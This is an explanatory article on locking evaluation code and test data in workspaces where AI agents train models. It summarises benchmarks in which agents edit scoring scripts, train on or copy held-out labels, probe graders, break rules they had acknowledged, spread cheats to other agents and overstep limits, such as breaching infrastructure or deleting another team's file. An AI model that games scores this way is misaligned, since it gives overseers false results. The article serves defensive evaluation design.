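# Locking evaluation code and held-out data in machine-learning workspaces used by AI agents

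## How an agent's workspace produces its score

A machine-learning engineering agent is an AI system, built around a large language model, that trains other models. Someone gives it a task and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of an image classifier. The agent edits code, runs the training, reads the result and tries again, sometimes for many hours without human guidance. It works in a folder of code, data and outputs called its workspace. In many set-ups, this folder also holds the code that computes the score and the data that the score depends on. The agent can then raise its score by building a better model or by interfering with the measurement. Locking the evaluation code and keeping the test data away from training are two restrictions that protect the measurement, and a workspace can have either, both or neither.

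Agents already do much of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Autoresearch, a much smaller system, shows the loop at its simplest. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) described how the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent one file to modify, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments on training a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. At that pace a person is unlikely to check each experiment, so which changes stay depends on the metric.

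### What the workspace holds

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark built around this kind of folder, and its layout is a convenient model for the rest. Each task comes with three scripts. The training script, `train_model.py`, fits a model to data. The evaluation script, or evaluator, `evaluate.py`, computes and reports the score. The third script, `metrics_ref.py`, holds a reference version of the same metric. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2).

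The workspace holds the data alongside the scripts, divided into three splits. The model learns from the training split. The validation split is for choosing between versions. For example, an engineer who has trained five models keeps the one that does best on it. The test split is the held-out data, used to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. The estimate is useful only if the test examples had no part in shaping the model.

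An agent can do all of its work without seeing the test labels. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), the agent sets aside part of the training data and computes a validation score on it. The agent uses this score only to choose among its attempts. The private test labels stay outside the agent's container (an isolated software environment), and a grading step that also runs outside it scores the final predictions.

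Many workspaces are looser than this because their evaluator runs inside the folder and needs the test labels, so the labels are in the folder too. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) prints the full instructions for one such workspace. The workspace's `test.csv` file includes the test labels, and the instructions forbid the agent to use them except through the evaluator. The task's metadata file lists the labels as both visible and off-limits.

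### One episode, from fresh copy to score

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. In Atinafu and Cohen's framework, a separate program called the runner manages each episode. The runner copies a clean template of the task's code and data into a new directory, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. The agent proposes patches, which are edits to specific files. The runner applies them, records which ones it accepted, and executes the training script, which produces a model. The evaluation script then scores the model on the test split and prints the result.

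That number is the reported metric. The runner also computes a second number, the true metric, by running the reference code on the same model and test split. The two match in an honest episode.

Real episodes are messier, as a trace in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair idea. In this benchmark, agents have ten hours on one graphics processor to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen test. Here the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model was Google's Gemma-3-4B, and the test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent first ran the evaluation script on 20 problems to get a baseline, which was zero. It searched the web for training data, then wrote a training script that included a filter to remove examples resembling the test problems. The first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six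 hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing configuration file and scored 0.287 on 150 problems. It then did a last round of training with 30,000 examples, scored 0.373, and submitted that model after 9 hours and 20 minutes.

The agent in that trace behaved well and even guarded against contamination without an error prompting it to. But every decision it made after the baseline was based on a number from a script it ran itself. Rank and colleagues relied on written rules against modifying the evaluation code or training on test data, and a language-model judge that audited the runs.

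### Two ways to a false score

Evaluator tampering changes how the score is computed or reported, so that it no longer reflects the model's performance. Train/test leakage is the use of held-out data during training. Both have occurred in PostTrainBench. In early versions, OpenAI's Codex agent modified the evaluation framework's code to inflate its scores. In later runs, under stricter prompts, Rank and colleagues counted 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents.

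Neither definition depends on the agent's motives. NIST, the US standards institute, took the same position in late 2025, saying that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the test designers' intent, regardless of what the model understood. An agent that edits the scoring code to fix a nonexistent bug still invalidates the score.

For example, if a model gets 820 of the 1,000 items in a test split right, its accuracy is 820/1,000, or 0.82.

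Suppose first that the agent edits only the evaluator, which now prints 0.95. The model still gets 820 items right, so the reference code returns 0.82 when run on the same model. Comparing the two scores reveals a difference of 0.13, which corresponds to 130 items that the edited evaluator counted as correct but the model got wrong.

Now suppose instead that the evaluator is untouched and the training script learns from the test items and their labels. The new model has memorised most of the answers and gets 990 of the 1,000 right. The evaluator prints 0.99. The reference code also returns 0.99. Give the same model 1,000 fresh items from the same source, though, and it gets about 820 right, no better than before. (For a model with an underlying accuracy of 0.82, the luck of the draw on 1,000 items moves the score by roughly 0.02 either way, so chance does not explain a drop from 0.99.)

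| | Reported metric | True metric | Accuracy on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 0.82 | 0.82 | about 0.82 |
| Evaluator tampering | 0.95 | 0.82 | about 0.82 |
| Train/test leakage | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 0.82 |

Comparing the reported metric with the true one therefore exposes the tampering but not the leakage. A more careful reference metric would not help, because both metrics apply the same formula to the model's predictions and the test labels. Leakage affects the predictions before they are scored, so any correct formula counts memorised answers as right. The "true" metric is only the correct score on this test split. Determining whether the split is still a valid test requires either a record of what the training code read or a score on data the agent never had.

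The BAITBENCH experiments show the same thing with real agents and a fixed, read-only evaluator. In one of the tasks every label was a coin flip, so a model could beat 50% accuracy only by luck or by fitting the labels in the visible test set. Prasad and colleagues rescored each solution on a hidden split. Where their judges had found cheating, accuracy was lower on the hidden data by a median of 0.250, compared with 0.005 elsewhere. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this difference is partly a result of how they identified cheating. Still, the evaluator was working correctly when it produced the inflated scores.

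In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers removed the rules that forbid specific kinds of cheating from PostTrainBench. One two-hour run scored 99.4% on HumanEval with a small model that had reached 53.0% in ten hours under the original rules. They marked the 99.4% run as cheating. A score that high after so little training is suspicious, but a leak that added only three or four points would look just like progress.

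### History: the corrupted reward channel

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, studied the gap between reported and true scores well before language-model agents existed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the observed reward as the true reward passed through a corruption function, which may change nothing in most situations and a great deal in a few. Its examples include a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high reward while losing every race, and an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper proves that no learning method can guarantee good results if every kind of corruption is possible. Its positive results need assumptions, including that the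 designers have made some situations safe from corruption. In a workspace, a protected copy of the evaluator serves a similar purpose to those safe situations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. It notes that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, which is no longer true.

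### Hashes, pristine copies and denied reads

Three simple tools do most of the work of protecting a workspace.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. One definition in NIST's *hash function* glossary entry compares it to a fingerprint because it depends on the file's entire contents, so changing one character of `evaluate.py` changes the hash. A runner can detect whether the evaluator has changed by hashing it before the agent starts and again after it finishes. The hashes don't show why the file changed, since correcting a typo in a comment alters the hash just as rigging the score does. A file's hash also doesn't cover the other files it calls. The Codex agent in PostTrainBench edited the evaluation framework, and a hash of the evaluation script alone would miss an edit of that kind.

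A pristine copy is an unmodified copy of the evaluator, kept where the agent cannot write. The score that counts comes from this copy, so the agent's edits to the evaluator in its workspace don't affect it, whereas a hash can only detect such edits. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software for deployment, goes further. When an agent submits its work, the grading program collects only the files that the task has declared gradable and discards the agent's environment. It then copies the collected files over pristine ones in a new environment and runs hidden checks there.

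Under an evaluator lock, the runner computes the true metric from pristine copies outside the workspace. Atinafu and Cohen let the agent patch any file in the workspace, including `metrics_ref.py`, so without these copies an agent could make the evaluator's score match the true metric by altering the evaluator and the reference in the same way.

In Atinafu and Cohen's framework, the runner's logging code sits between the scripts and the files. For every read or write, it records which script made the request, the path requested, and whether that path belongs to the training, validation or test data or to a "leak" file, one that gives away test answers. When a policy bars training code from the test data, the system refuses to open a test file for that code, which is called a denied read. The system raises a `PermissionError`, Python's standard error for refused access, and logs the attempt.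 The evaluator must be able to open the same file later, so the system has to distinguish between training and evaluation, as well as between files.

### What the threat model covers

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In Atinafu and Cohen's threat model, the agent can propose any edit to any file in the workspace and can read any file that no policy blocks. They exclude attacks on the underlying operating system, such as breaking out of the environment or exploiting the kernel, and information leaks through channels other than file reads. They do not present their framework as a complete security sandbox.

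These limits are reasonable for a study of scoring, but they matter in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it uses for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. File rules inside a workspace do not protect against an agent that can compromise the infrastructure.

Some gaps lie outside the operating system. Several of the agents that Rank and colleagues flagged had loaded the test questions from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and a rule about local files does not prevent such a download. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly to train its model, then submitted a finished one that its developer had already released. The evaluator correctly scored the model it received, but the agent had not trained that model.

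## Four workspace policies and what each one blocks

Atinafu and Cohen define four trust regimes by turning two protections on or off. One protection takes the score from a copy of the evaluator that the agent cannot edit. The other stops training code from opening the held-out data. The regime with neither protection is `mutable`. The protected copy alone is an evaluator lock (`evalhashlock`), the read restriction alone is train-side denial (`train_deny`), and both together are a full lock (`full_locked`).

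### What each regime allows

In the mutable regime, the agent can edit every file in the workspace, and the training script can open all three data splits. The score is whatever the workspace's `evaluate.py` prints. Many research folders work this way, which causes little trouble when the person running the experiments also wants to know how good the model is, but an agent may be told only about the score.

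The regime also weakens the comparison of reported and true metrics, because the agent can edit the reference code along with the evaluator. In any unlocked workspace, a tampering rate based only on this comparison is therefore a lower bound. Reviewers could still find the edits in the patch log.

Some new benchmarks are still close to the mutable regime. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 tasks in which agents start from the code of research papers and try to beat the published results. The scoring script runs an `evaluate()` function from the agent's solution and converts the result into a percentage improvement. The defence against gaming is a set of checks. One parses the code for hard-coded results, another looks for the model files and logs that a real training run would leave, and language models can review the code and the record of the run. The rate of detected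 gaming reached 47.9% with one agent design and was zero with the other. The zero is hard to interpret because Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the checks miss gaming or flag a legitimate run.

With an evaluator lock, the runner computes the official score from pristine copies of the evaluator and test split kept outside the agent's workspace. The agent can still edit the evaluator in its workspace, and training code can still read the test split.

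Despite its name, `evalhashlock` protects the result through the pristine copy of the evaluator rather than the hash. If the runner only compared hashes, it would have no correct score to use once the file had changed. The operator would have to either discard the run, even if the agent had only tidied a comment, or keep a score that may be false. The hash is still useful for recording how often agents change the evaluator when doing so gains them nothing.

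The BAITBENCH tasks come close to locking only the evaluator, since the evaluator is read-only but the test labels are readable. Prasad and colleagues had language models judge the runs, and 57.1% of the verdicts were reward hacking, their term for this kind of cheating.

Under train-side denial, the training script cannot open the test split, but the agent may edit the evaluator and reference code that produce the score. The restriction has to cover every copy of the held-out data, which is easy to get wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines a task in which an agent must train the smallest neural network that reaches a required accuracy on held-out positions from the game Connect-3. The task isolated its reference solution, but the step that built the agent's environment also wrote the test positions and their labels into that environment, so the agent could read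 the answers from the start. The records contain no proof that an agent used them. The recommended fix is to generate the held-out split inside an isolated judging step and keep it there.

The Connect-3 task has another weakness that a rule about training code would not cover. The scoring program imports a file the agent can edit and calls its prediction function, so agent-written code runs during evaluation, when access to the test labels is normally legitimate. A policy that separates training from evaluation needs to treat the agent's prediction code as untrusted in both phases.

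Under the full lock, training code can read only the training and validation splits, and the score comes from the pristine copy. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used file permissions to similar effect on seven tasks from machine-learning competitions. Agents could modify only the directory that held their method. The evaluation scripts were read-only, and agents could not see the held-out test data during development. They tuned their methods on a separate development set while the system saved a snapshot of the code after each change. After the agent finished, the system ran the snapshot with the best development score on the test set, so the agent could not use the test score to improve its method. *MELD* (2026), a system in which several agents do research together, keeps its evaluators outside the workspace and restores the protected scoring files before each validation.

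### The scripted attacks

When an ordinary agent does not cheat, the workspace policy may have stopped it, or it may never have tried. A scripted attack removes this ambiguity because it is a fixed program that tries a known route to a false score every time it runs.

Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks for both routes on all three of their tasks. They tested four regimes with two backbones (the language models inside the agent), TinyLlama and Qwen. They ran 40 episodes per task for each combination of regime and backbone, which makes 120 episodes per combination and 960 in total.

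| Regime | Agent can edit the code behind the score | Training code can read held-out data | Success rate, evaluator tampering | Success rate, train/test leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator lock | No | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Train-side denial | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| Full lock | No | No | 0% | 0% |

Each protection blocked only the attack it was built for. Under the evaluator lock, the unmodified evaluation code correctly computed the accuracy of a model that had used the test data. Train-side denial kept the training script from reaching the test data but did not prevent tampering with the evaluator, so the workspace still reported a false score.

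Zero successes in 120 episodes does not prove that the true success rate is zero. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), which runs from 0 to 0 when the observed rate is zero. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error from p rather than from the observed rate.

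With an observed rate of zero, a value of p stays in the interval if p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 3.84 × (1 − p)/n, and solving for p gives

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For n = 120, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.84/123.84, so the interval runs from 0 to about 3.1%. (A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives 3/120, or 2.5%.) For a single task with 40 episodes, the upper end is 3.84/43.84, almost 9%. For 120 successes out of 120, the same calculation gives a lower end of 96.9%.

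The interval behind the 3.1% figure treats the episodes as 120 independent draws from one process, but a fixed script makes nearly the same moves each time, so 3.1% is not the chance that an attack gets through. If the system refuses to open the test file for the training script in the first episode, it will almost certainly refuse the same request in the last. The repetitions are useful for catching accidents, such as a permission rule that occasionally fails to load, but they provide no information about a different attack. For instance, Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their file logging can miss reads by subprocesses (separate programs that a script starts), and the 3.1% figure doesn't indicate how well a regime that depends on that logging would handle such reads.

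An experiment would need many different attacks to support a claim about attacks in general. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. It reviewed 456 runs from three public agent benchmarks, identified 419 exploit episodes, some spontaneous and some elicited by researchers, and worked out which episodes each common protection would have made impossible on its own. Mounting the task files read-only, a simpler protection similar to the evaluator lock, would have closed the route in only about a third of the tasks where agents had gained control of trusted files or state. The remaining routes went through the surrounding software environment, a running service or the submission itself. These benchmarks cover many kinds of computer work, so the fraction does not carry over directly to a machine-learning workspace. Still, the gap between one third and the clean result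 in the scripted experiment suggests how much the result depends on the choice of attack.

### Are the two routes independent?

In the scripted results, the evaluator lock affects only tampering and train-side denial affects only leakage. The two routes are independent at any single moment in a run. Zheng and colleagues note that hidden tests may remain secret even while the program that applies them is writable. Over a longer episode, the routes are connected because the evaluator has to read the held-out data, so a team can't deal with each one separately.

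Train-side denial prevents the training script from opening the test split, but the evaluator must still open it to score the model. In an episode with two rounds of training and scoring, an agent that is allowed to edit the evaluator has some control over what the evaluator does with the test data in round one and what it leaves in the workspace. In round two, the training script still cannot open the test split, but it can open any files the evaluator wrote. The policy restricts access to particular files and does not track where their contents go, so held-out data can reach the training run even if every file request complies with the policy.

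Computer security calls this a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that a less privileged program manages to misuse. Zheng and colleagues draw the same comparison. Their framework checks whether the agent can see protected data directly, and separately checks what leaves the scoring step, such as logs, feedback and files that survive into a later round.

The number of rounds affects whether an edited evaluator can leak test data into training. If an episode has one training run followed by one evaluation, and the runner controls the order, training ends before the evaluator opens the test data, so nothing the evaluator then writes can influence the model. The zero leakage reported under train-side denial covers only the direct reads that the script attempted, not leakage through an edited evaluator.

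An unedited evaluator also passes some information back to the agent, but much less. An accuracy on 1,000 test items can take 1,001 values, so one score carries at most about 10 bits. For a ten-class task such as CIFAR-10, with every class equally likely, the 1,000 labels contain about 3,320 bits, so conveying them all would take more than 300 scores even in theory. An evaluator that the agent can rewrite could pass on the whole label file in one round. An agent can still exploit the scores from an unedited evaluator. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that called the grader 128 times to tune its thresholds on hidden-test accuracy.

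Agents have turned evaluation material into training data without being asked to. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had analysed its model's failures on BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. It identified the failed items by sample number and generated training examples to address them, which required only the evaluator's detailed results. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a medical test, and wrote training data to match the themes and marking criteria it found there. PostTrainBench did not deny file reads, so neither case shows an agent defeating train-side denial.

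It is less clear how often agents would edit an evaluator for this purpose. Among the exploit episodes that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, 110 began with one kind of weakness and ended with another, and in 106 of these the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. The most common combinations started with control of trusted files and ended with a false reward or a scoring step that accepts a failure as a pass. Access to protected information came at the start of a chain 69 times and at the end only 4 times. A leak through an edited evaluator would start with control of trusted code and end with access to protected information, and the corpus contains little evidence that this was common.

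Train-side denial depends on the evaluator lock once an episode has more than one round. The evaluator lock works without train-side denial, because being able to read the test data does not help an agent change a pristine evaluator. Even with both in place, the agent still receives the ordinary score, so the full lock reduces this channel without closing it.

### Choosing a regime from what the agent can write and read

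Choosing a policy can start with checking whether the agent can write to anything that determines the score. This includes the evaluator, the reference metric, the files they import, the test labels and the place where the result is stored. If the agent can write to any of these, the workspace needs an evaluator lock that covers all of them. Labels are easy to forget, but an unmodified evaluator will still produce a false score if it reads altered labels. Moukpe and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which agents modified the files containing the correct answers.

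The other inventory should list the held-out data that either the training code or the agent itself can read, including duplicates and files derived from the originals. An agent that can read test items can copy them into a training script, which then doesn't need to open a test file. Rank and colleagues found data-preparation scripts in which agents had written out benchmark questions and passed them off as synthetic examples. If either the agent or its training code can read held-out data, the workspace needs a rule that blocks both from reading it.

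A workspace needs the full lock if it exposes both the evaluation code and the held-out data, as any folder with an ordinary evaluation script and its test labels does. The evaluator lock is enough by itself when the agent cannot reach any held-out data, for example when a grader outside the agent's container holds the labels. It is also a reasonable minimum when the operator plans to rescore the final model on fresh data. The mutable regime suits exploratory work in which nobody will rely on the score, and experiments that measure how often agents cheat.

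Train-side denial without an evaluator lock is much harder to justify. Over several rounds, the agent can use the editable evaluator to undermine the denial, and even in a single round it can falsify the result. A team that has to add the protections one at a time should therefore start with the evaluator lock. Atinafu and Cohen's study also supports this order, since its unscripted agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of their episodes and never attempted leakage. The BAITBENCH results are a reason to add train-side denial as well.

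## What agents do when no attack is scripted

Scripted attacks show which ways of cheating a workspace leaves open. A team deciding what to lock first also needs to know which of these its agents use when nobody tells them to cheat. Atinafu and Cohen's unscripted runs suggest starting with the evaluator, but other studies, which used much stronger models, mostly suggest starting with the held-out data.

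### Half the episodes, on two small models

Atinafu and Cohen told two agent designs, `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`, to improve the metric, without instructing them to tamper with the evaluator or use test data. Each design ran 40 episodes on each of the three tasks for every combination of regime and backbone, for a total of 1,920 episodes. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes, but the runner logged no attempts by training code to open the test data. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the agents could edit the evaluator used for scoring, and none did when the runner scored from pristine copies.

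On these numbers the evaluator lock does all the work and train-side denial does nothing. The details make that conclusion much less secure.

The backbone models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B-chat, with about 7 billion. Both are much smaller than the models companies now use for research. The study also counts any patch to `evaluate.py` as an attempt, so a small model's clumsy edit is recorded the same way as one that rigs the score. Not all the edits were harmless, though, since reported scores were well above the true ones in the regimes where the evaluator could be edited.

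The 50% rate is odd because two models of such different sizes have no obvious reason to tamper equally often. Even if each episode were an independent coin flip, the share in 240 episodes would typically differ from 50% by about three percentage points (√(0.25/240) ≈ 0.032). A simpler explanation is that one agent design edited the evaluator in every episode and the other never did, which would give 120 out of 240 with any underlying model. This is a guess, since the paper reports only pooled results for the two designs, and the rounded figure of 0.5 may hide small differences. If the guess is right, the 50% reflects the mix of designs in the experiment, and adding a third design that left the evaluator alone would have cut it to 33%.

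Finding no leakage attempts in 240 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, by the formula used earlier for the scripted attacks. That bound applies only to these two models under this prompt, and Atinafu and Cohen warn against reading their results as a claim about language-model agents in general.

### What stronger agents do with visible labels

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a user keeps demanding a better score. In a small first experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote a script to predict income from census records, using 600 training examples and 200 public evaluation examples whose labels they could read. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each round, the agent received its public accuracy and a request to improve it. In all ten runs, the public score reached 100%, while average accuracy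 on the hidden examples stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels at round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at round 3.6.

The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks built from Kaggle competition datasets: 10 with tables, 12 with text and 12 with images. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. In each round, the agent edits the prediction code and calls a command that trains and scores the model. A simulated user then reports the public score and pushes for a higher one. The workspace contains the labels of the public evaluation split, as stated in the agent's prompt. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, marked a run as exploitative if the code in any round used those labels as a shortcut.

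The judge marked 403 runs (30%) as exploiting the labels, covering all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 agents. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but the rates for each model family fit 403 better. The four GPT agents exploited the labels in 61.0% of their 408 runs and the five Claude agents in 27.3% of their 510, about 388 runs in all. If the total is 403, that leaves 15 for the three LLaMA models and DeepSeek R1, a rate of about 4%. A total of 462 would leave 74, or 18%, which doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' description of these models as rarely exploiting the labels.

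The GPT agents' code copied the labels straight into the predictions in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds, while the Claude agents' code trained on the labels in 70.8% of theirs. A rule that covers only the training script would miss the copying. Training on the labels is harder to spot from the score. A third of the exploitative Claude runs reached the round limit without a perfect public score, compared with 7% of the exploitative GPT runs. A reviewer who looks only for perfect scores would miss these runs.

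#### Capability and pressure

Chen and colleagues found that agents that did better on the hidden data also exploited more. The tasks use different metrics, so they ranked the agents within each task by their best hidden score and rescaled the rank to run from 0 to 1:

capability on a task = 1 − (rank − 1)/(number of agents − 1).

With 13 agents, the best on a task gets a score of 1, the seventh gets 0.5 and the last gets 0. The Spearman correlation between agents' average scores across tasks and their exploitation rates was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

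This is a strong correlation, but it rests on 13 agents from four families and may partly reflect differences between recent GPT and Claude models and older LLaMA ones. Capability does not explain why exploitation rates differed by a factor of two between GPT and Claude, since their average hidden-data ranks were close (0.62 and 0.58). The capability measure also penalises agents that exploit early, because a run stops once the public score is perfect and the agent has no more rounds to improve its model. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs and had a capability score of only 0.58.

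Pressure from the user also mattered. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the simulated user's tone, running each of four agents once on each of three tasks for every tone. By round five, agents had exploited the labels in 3 of 12 runs under mild encouragement, 7 under moderate pressure and 9 under insistent demands, but only 5 when the user swore at them. The first exploit came at round 19.67 on average with the mild user and 4.08 with the insistent one. The messages differed in more than tone, since some of the mild ones included requests for a "clean" improvement, which may itself have discouraged cheating. The main benchmark used the insistent user, so its 30% applies to agents under constant demands for a higher score.

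### Shortcuts that neither lock closes

Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data and left agents free to ignore them, unlike ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In one BAITBENCH task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training and test data. The value to predict is

y = (a learnable function of the features) + (a fixed offset for the entity) + noise.

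The features contain no information about the offset. An agent can estimate it by averaging the entity's values in the training data. This reduces error on the visible test set but doesn't help with entities the model has never seen. In another task, every test row has near-copies in the training data with the same target. The coin-flip task has no pattern to learn.

The judges found cheating in 82.5% of verdicts on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. The shortcuts in the first two tasks need only the training labels, which an agent can read even under a full lock. To remove these shortcuts, the task builder has to split the data so that no entity or duplicate appears in both the training and held-out sets. Most of the overall 57.1% rate is therefore weak evidence for train-side denial.

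The coin-flip task is better evidence. Agents frequently broke its instructions by reading the test labels and using them to score candidate models. The judges counted this as cheating only if it carried over into the submitted solution, so 16.3% understates how often agents used off-limits data.

On the other two tasks the judges may have been too strict. They were instructed to count a solution as reward hacking even when ordinary optimisation had produced the gap between visible and hidden scores. Plenty of data scientists would use an entity identifier as a feature without suspecting a problem, and half of the runs had no rule against it. But ignorance does not explain every case. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges marked as cheating, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its notes.

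### Prompts as a substitute for locks

Adding a rule to the prompt is easier than building a lock. Chen and colleagues tested two wordings on the same three tasks and four agents, again with 12 runs per setting. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. A softer wording told the agent to treat the labels as part of a held-out test split rather than as training or tuning data, and 9 of 12 runs still exploited them. With a direct ban beginning "Do not use public evaluation labels for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction", 1 of 12 did.

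Twelve runs support only a rough estimate. The direct ban clearly helped these agents, but the rate under it, 1 in 12, has a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.5% to 35%, so the true rate could be anywhere in that range. The softer wording may have had no effect, because the interval for 9 in 12 (47% to 91%) overlaps the interval for 12 out of 12, which starts at 76%.

One case suggests that the softer wording failed because it mentioned training and tuning on the labels but not copying them. On a task to locate characters in historical Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the prompt and concluded that it should not train on the labels. It then copied them into its submission, scoring 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the hidden data. On a different task with the direct ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed using the labels, then reread the instruction and went back to ordinary methods.

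BAITBENCH gives a much less encouraging result. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on leakage, duplicates, entity overlap and similar shortcuts, and the cheating rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid did not reduce cheating. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it. Among matched pairs of runs that cheated both with and without the added rule, the share in which the agent openly called its method invalid rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it, but the agents still submitted the solutions.

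These results conflict less than they seem to. BAITBENCH's standard instructions already banned direct use of the test labels, so its 6.2-point drop is the effect of adding a further rule, mostly on shortcuts in the training data. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of banning use of the labels. A plausible reading is that agents follow a rule that names a specific action on a specific file much better than one that asks them to judge whether a gain will generalise.

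PostTrainBench relies on written rules instead of locks, and it shows how well agents follow specific rules over longer runs. Rank and colleagues flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contamination 12 times in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. They never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rules probably still prevent a good deal of cheating. When Prasad and colleagues removed four of the rules, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original prompt, though the two groups of runs used different time limits and base models.

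In a long run, an agent may break a rule it acknowledged earlier, and wording the rule better may not prevent this. About two and a half hours into one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data. At about hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the API for this. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context, the text it can take into account at any one time.

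An agent can also break a rule while trying to follow it if it doesn't know which data the rule covers. The public copy of the BFCL function-calling test has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max frequently missed this, and Rank and colleagues found contamination with three of the four base models it trained for that test.

### Agents that see each other's work

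In all of these experiments, agents worked alone. In shared projects, one agent's false score can become another agent's starting point. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves.

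Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. When agents started a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

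A tampering rate measured on single agents is therefore probably too low for a shared machine-learning workspace. An evaluator lock makes an edited evaluator useless, but if the edit stays in the project's shared history, other agents may spend their time copying it or apply the general idea to a route that is still open. Keeping rejected patches in a log that only the operators can read seems a sensible precaution, though Vaid's experiments involved passing visible tests rather than training models.

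### Rates for the newest models

In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. By December, news stories were reporting that the newest models cheat far less. The primary source for those stories is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

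Cheating rates vary widely between developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. A team can therefore change its exposure to cheating greatly by switching models, even if it leaves the workspace as it is.

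These rates come from a much broader set of tasks than model training. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the benchmark counts both crossing a boundary and tampering with a scorer as cheating (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that rarely cheats on this benchmark may still train on a test file it finds in its own folder.

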